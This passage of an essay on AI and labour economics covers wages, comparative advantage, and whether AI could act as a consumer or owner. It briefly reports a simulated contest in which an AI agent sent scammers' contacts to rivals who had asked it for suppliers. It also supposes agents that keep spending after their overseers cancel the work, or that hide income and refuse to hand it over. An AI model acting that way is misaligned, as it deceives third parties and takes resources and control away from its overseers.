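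Even if total wages rise, some people can lose a lot. When AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with a certain skill could do, those people's wages immediately fall to the cost of the compute needed for the task, unless compute is still so scarce that firms automate the task slowly.

Cowen thinks mass unemployment is unlikely because of comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading with someone who is better at everything. A 2026 LessWrong essay about economics after AGI replies that this principle guarantees a trade but not a living wage. A surgeon hires an assistant because she can't operate during the hours she spends filing, but an AI can start another copy of itself to do the extra work. The essay estimates that if AI became as good a substitute for people in general as it already is for writers of dull advertising copy, wages could fall to a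 ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which is less than a tenth of a cent an hour at the US federal minimum of $7.25. Wages could fall that far only if people couldn't support themselves by trading with one another, so the dispute also depends on who controls land and energy.

### Capital that behaves like a population

Both models treat AI as something that people own and rent out. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re*, objects that the usual division between labour and capital hides what advanced AI would be like. He uses the term for AI that can do what ambitious adults do, such as found and run companies, learn new skills and control unfamiliar robots. He stresses that no such AI existed when he wrote.

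Byrnes compares the arrival of advanced AI to population growth. New people in a country compete for existing jobs, but they also start businesses and buy things, which creates work for others. Manufactured products tend to get cheaper as their makers gain experience. AI would combine the two effects, because more AI would find more work for AI to do, and making more of it would lower its cost. Byrnes concludes that the market could not settle at a stable price and quantity, and that growth would lead to more growth.

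Several economists in the comments agreed with Byrnes, and one said that many colleagues assume AI will remain a tool. Others thought he was attacking a caricature. One pointed out that supply can equal demand at every moment while both keep growing, and that economists study this all the time. The same commenter expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow the process. Byrnes answered that AI would redesign products to avoid scarce parts. He could be right in the long run, but building a new kind of chip factory takes years, and forecasts for the next decade have to account for that delay.

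### Whether an AI can be a customer

The longest exchange in the comments was about what AI would buy. A commenter argued that people are final consumers because they buy some things for their own sake, whereas a machine normally buys things to earn its owner more money later. Byrnes replied that many people also spend money on ambitious projects, such as the rocket company into which Jeff Bezos puts about $2 billion a year, and that the economy would not collapse if everyone spent their money on rockets instead of films. An AI trying to cure cancer would likewise buy laboratories and equipment.

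The commenter thought this depended on whose money it was and what they expected in return. If rich people spend their own money on rockets for pleasure, that is consumption. If every listed company suddenly put all its funds into rockets, lenders' and shareholders' investments would lose much of their value, and the result would look like an economic collapse. An AI that spends as its owner wishes adds no new consumer, so the commenter wanted Byrnes to show that AI would make its own spending decisions.

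Byrnes called this mere accounting and gave the example of a slave owner, who would record food for slaves as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the slaves became indentured servants, their food would count as consumption and measured GDP would rise, even though they ate the same meals and did the same work.

Byrnes can predict a boom without assuming that AI has its own goals, because a supplier of laboratory equipment gets the same order whether the AI or its owner wants the cure. He even says that if AI does what people intend, its projects will be the ones its programmers gave it. But the commenter's distinction matters to the owner, who gets a cure if the AI is pursuing the owner's goals but may get nothing if it is pursuing its own.

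### Institutions that models take for granted

The 2026 essay argues more broadly that economists often change the numbers in their models but not their assumptions about society. They assume the law protects property, although property is often just an entry in a database that a state must be willing and able to enforce. They also assume people know what they want, although a much more capable AI might change people's tastes as easily as parents change a five-year-old's. And they count separate firms and workers, which is difficult if AI agents can copy themselves and merge.

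The essay calculates that if a forecast ignores ten such issues, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the forecast has a 0.6% chance of holding (0.6¹⁰). This is too harsh, because it assumes that the issues are independent and that a mistake about any one overturns the result. One commenter noted that the essay gave no clear example of a model that fails this way, and thought predictions of fast growth and a shrinking labour share would hold even if AI systems became consumers.

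Cowen also expects AI to change institutions, but he thinks people will have to rebuild nearly all of them and that this will take much longer than a year or two. Americans needed about 40 years to make full use of electricity. He expects most people to work harder during the rebuilding and to gain leisure only later. If he is right, models that assume today's institutions might be useful for some years, but not for the long run that Restrepo describes.

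### What goals of its own would change

AI changes the wages of the trainee, the accountant and the partner because it can do certain work at a certain cost, whatever its goals. Restrepo's ceiling on wages and the growth in Byrnes's argument also require only that AI be autonomous. An obedient agent can found a company, look for customers and order supplies if its owner asks it to make money that way. It can also bargain hard. A commenter on the 2026 essay cited a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses in which Claude Opus 4.6 sent scammers' contact details to rivals who had asked it to recommend suppliers. Doing this requires no goal beyond winning the contest.

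Suppose instead that the AI agents working for the partner bargained on their own behalf, and all refused to work for less than 0.90 each, up from 0.85. The partner would then earn 13.3 × 0.10 = 1.33, less than the 1.58 earned before AI. The owners of the compute could form a cartel and charge the same price, so the partner's loss doesn't depend on what the AI agents want. But the owners would keep the extra 0.05 per agent, whereas agents with their own goals would want to spend it on those goals.

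A law letting AI systems hold bank accounts would likewise change little if each system spent the money as a person wished, because it would be acting as a kind of trustee. A system would be an owner in the full sense only if it used the money for itself. In the accounting project, for example, an agent with a budget might keep paying for servers after the directors had cancelled the work. The experiments and incidents up to late 2026 give little reason to think that present systems have goals large enough to lead them to seek property.

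If such goals did appear, they would matter most in an economy like Restrepo's, where nearly all income comes from compute. He suggests sharing this income through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource. Both proposals depend on the income belonging to people, and AI systems with their own goals might hide some of it or refuse to hand it over. Byrnes adds that economics courses teach why trade is better than isolation, but a strong enough party may do even better by taking what it wants. An obedient AI could also take things on its owner's orders, but the stolen income would still go to a person.
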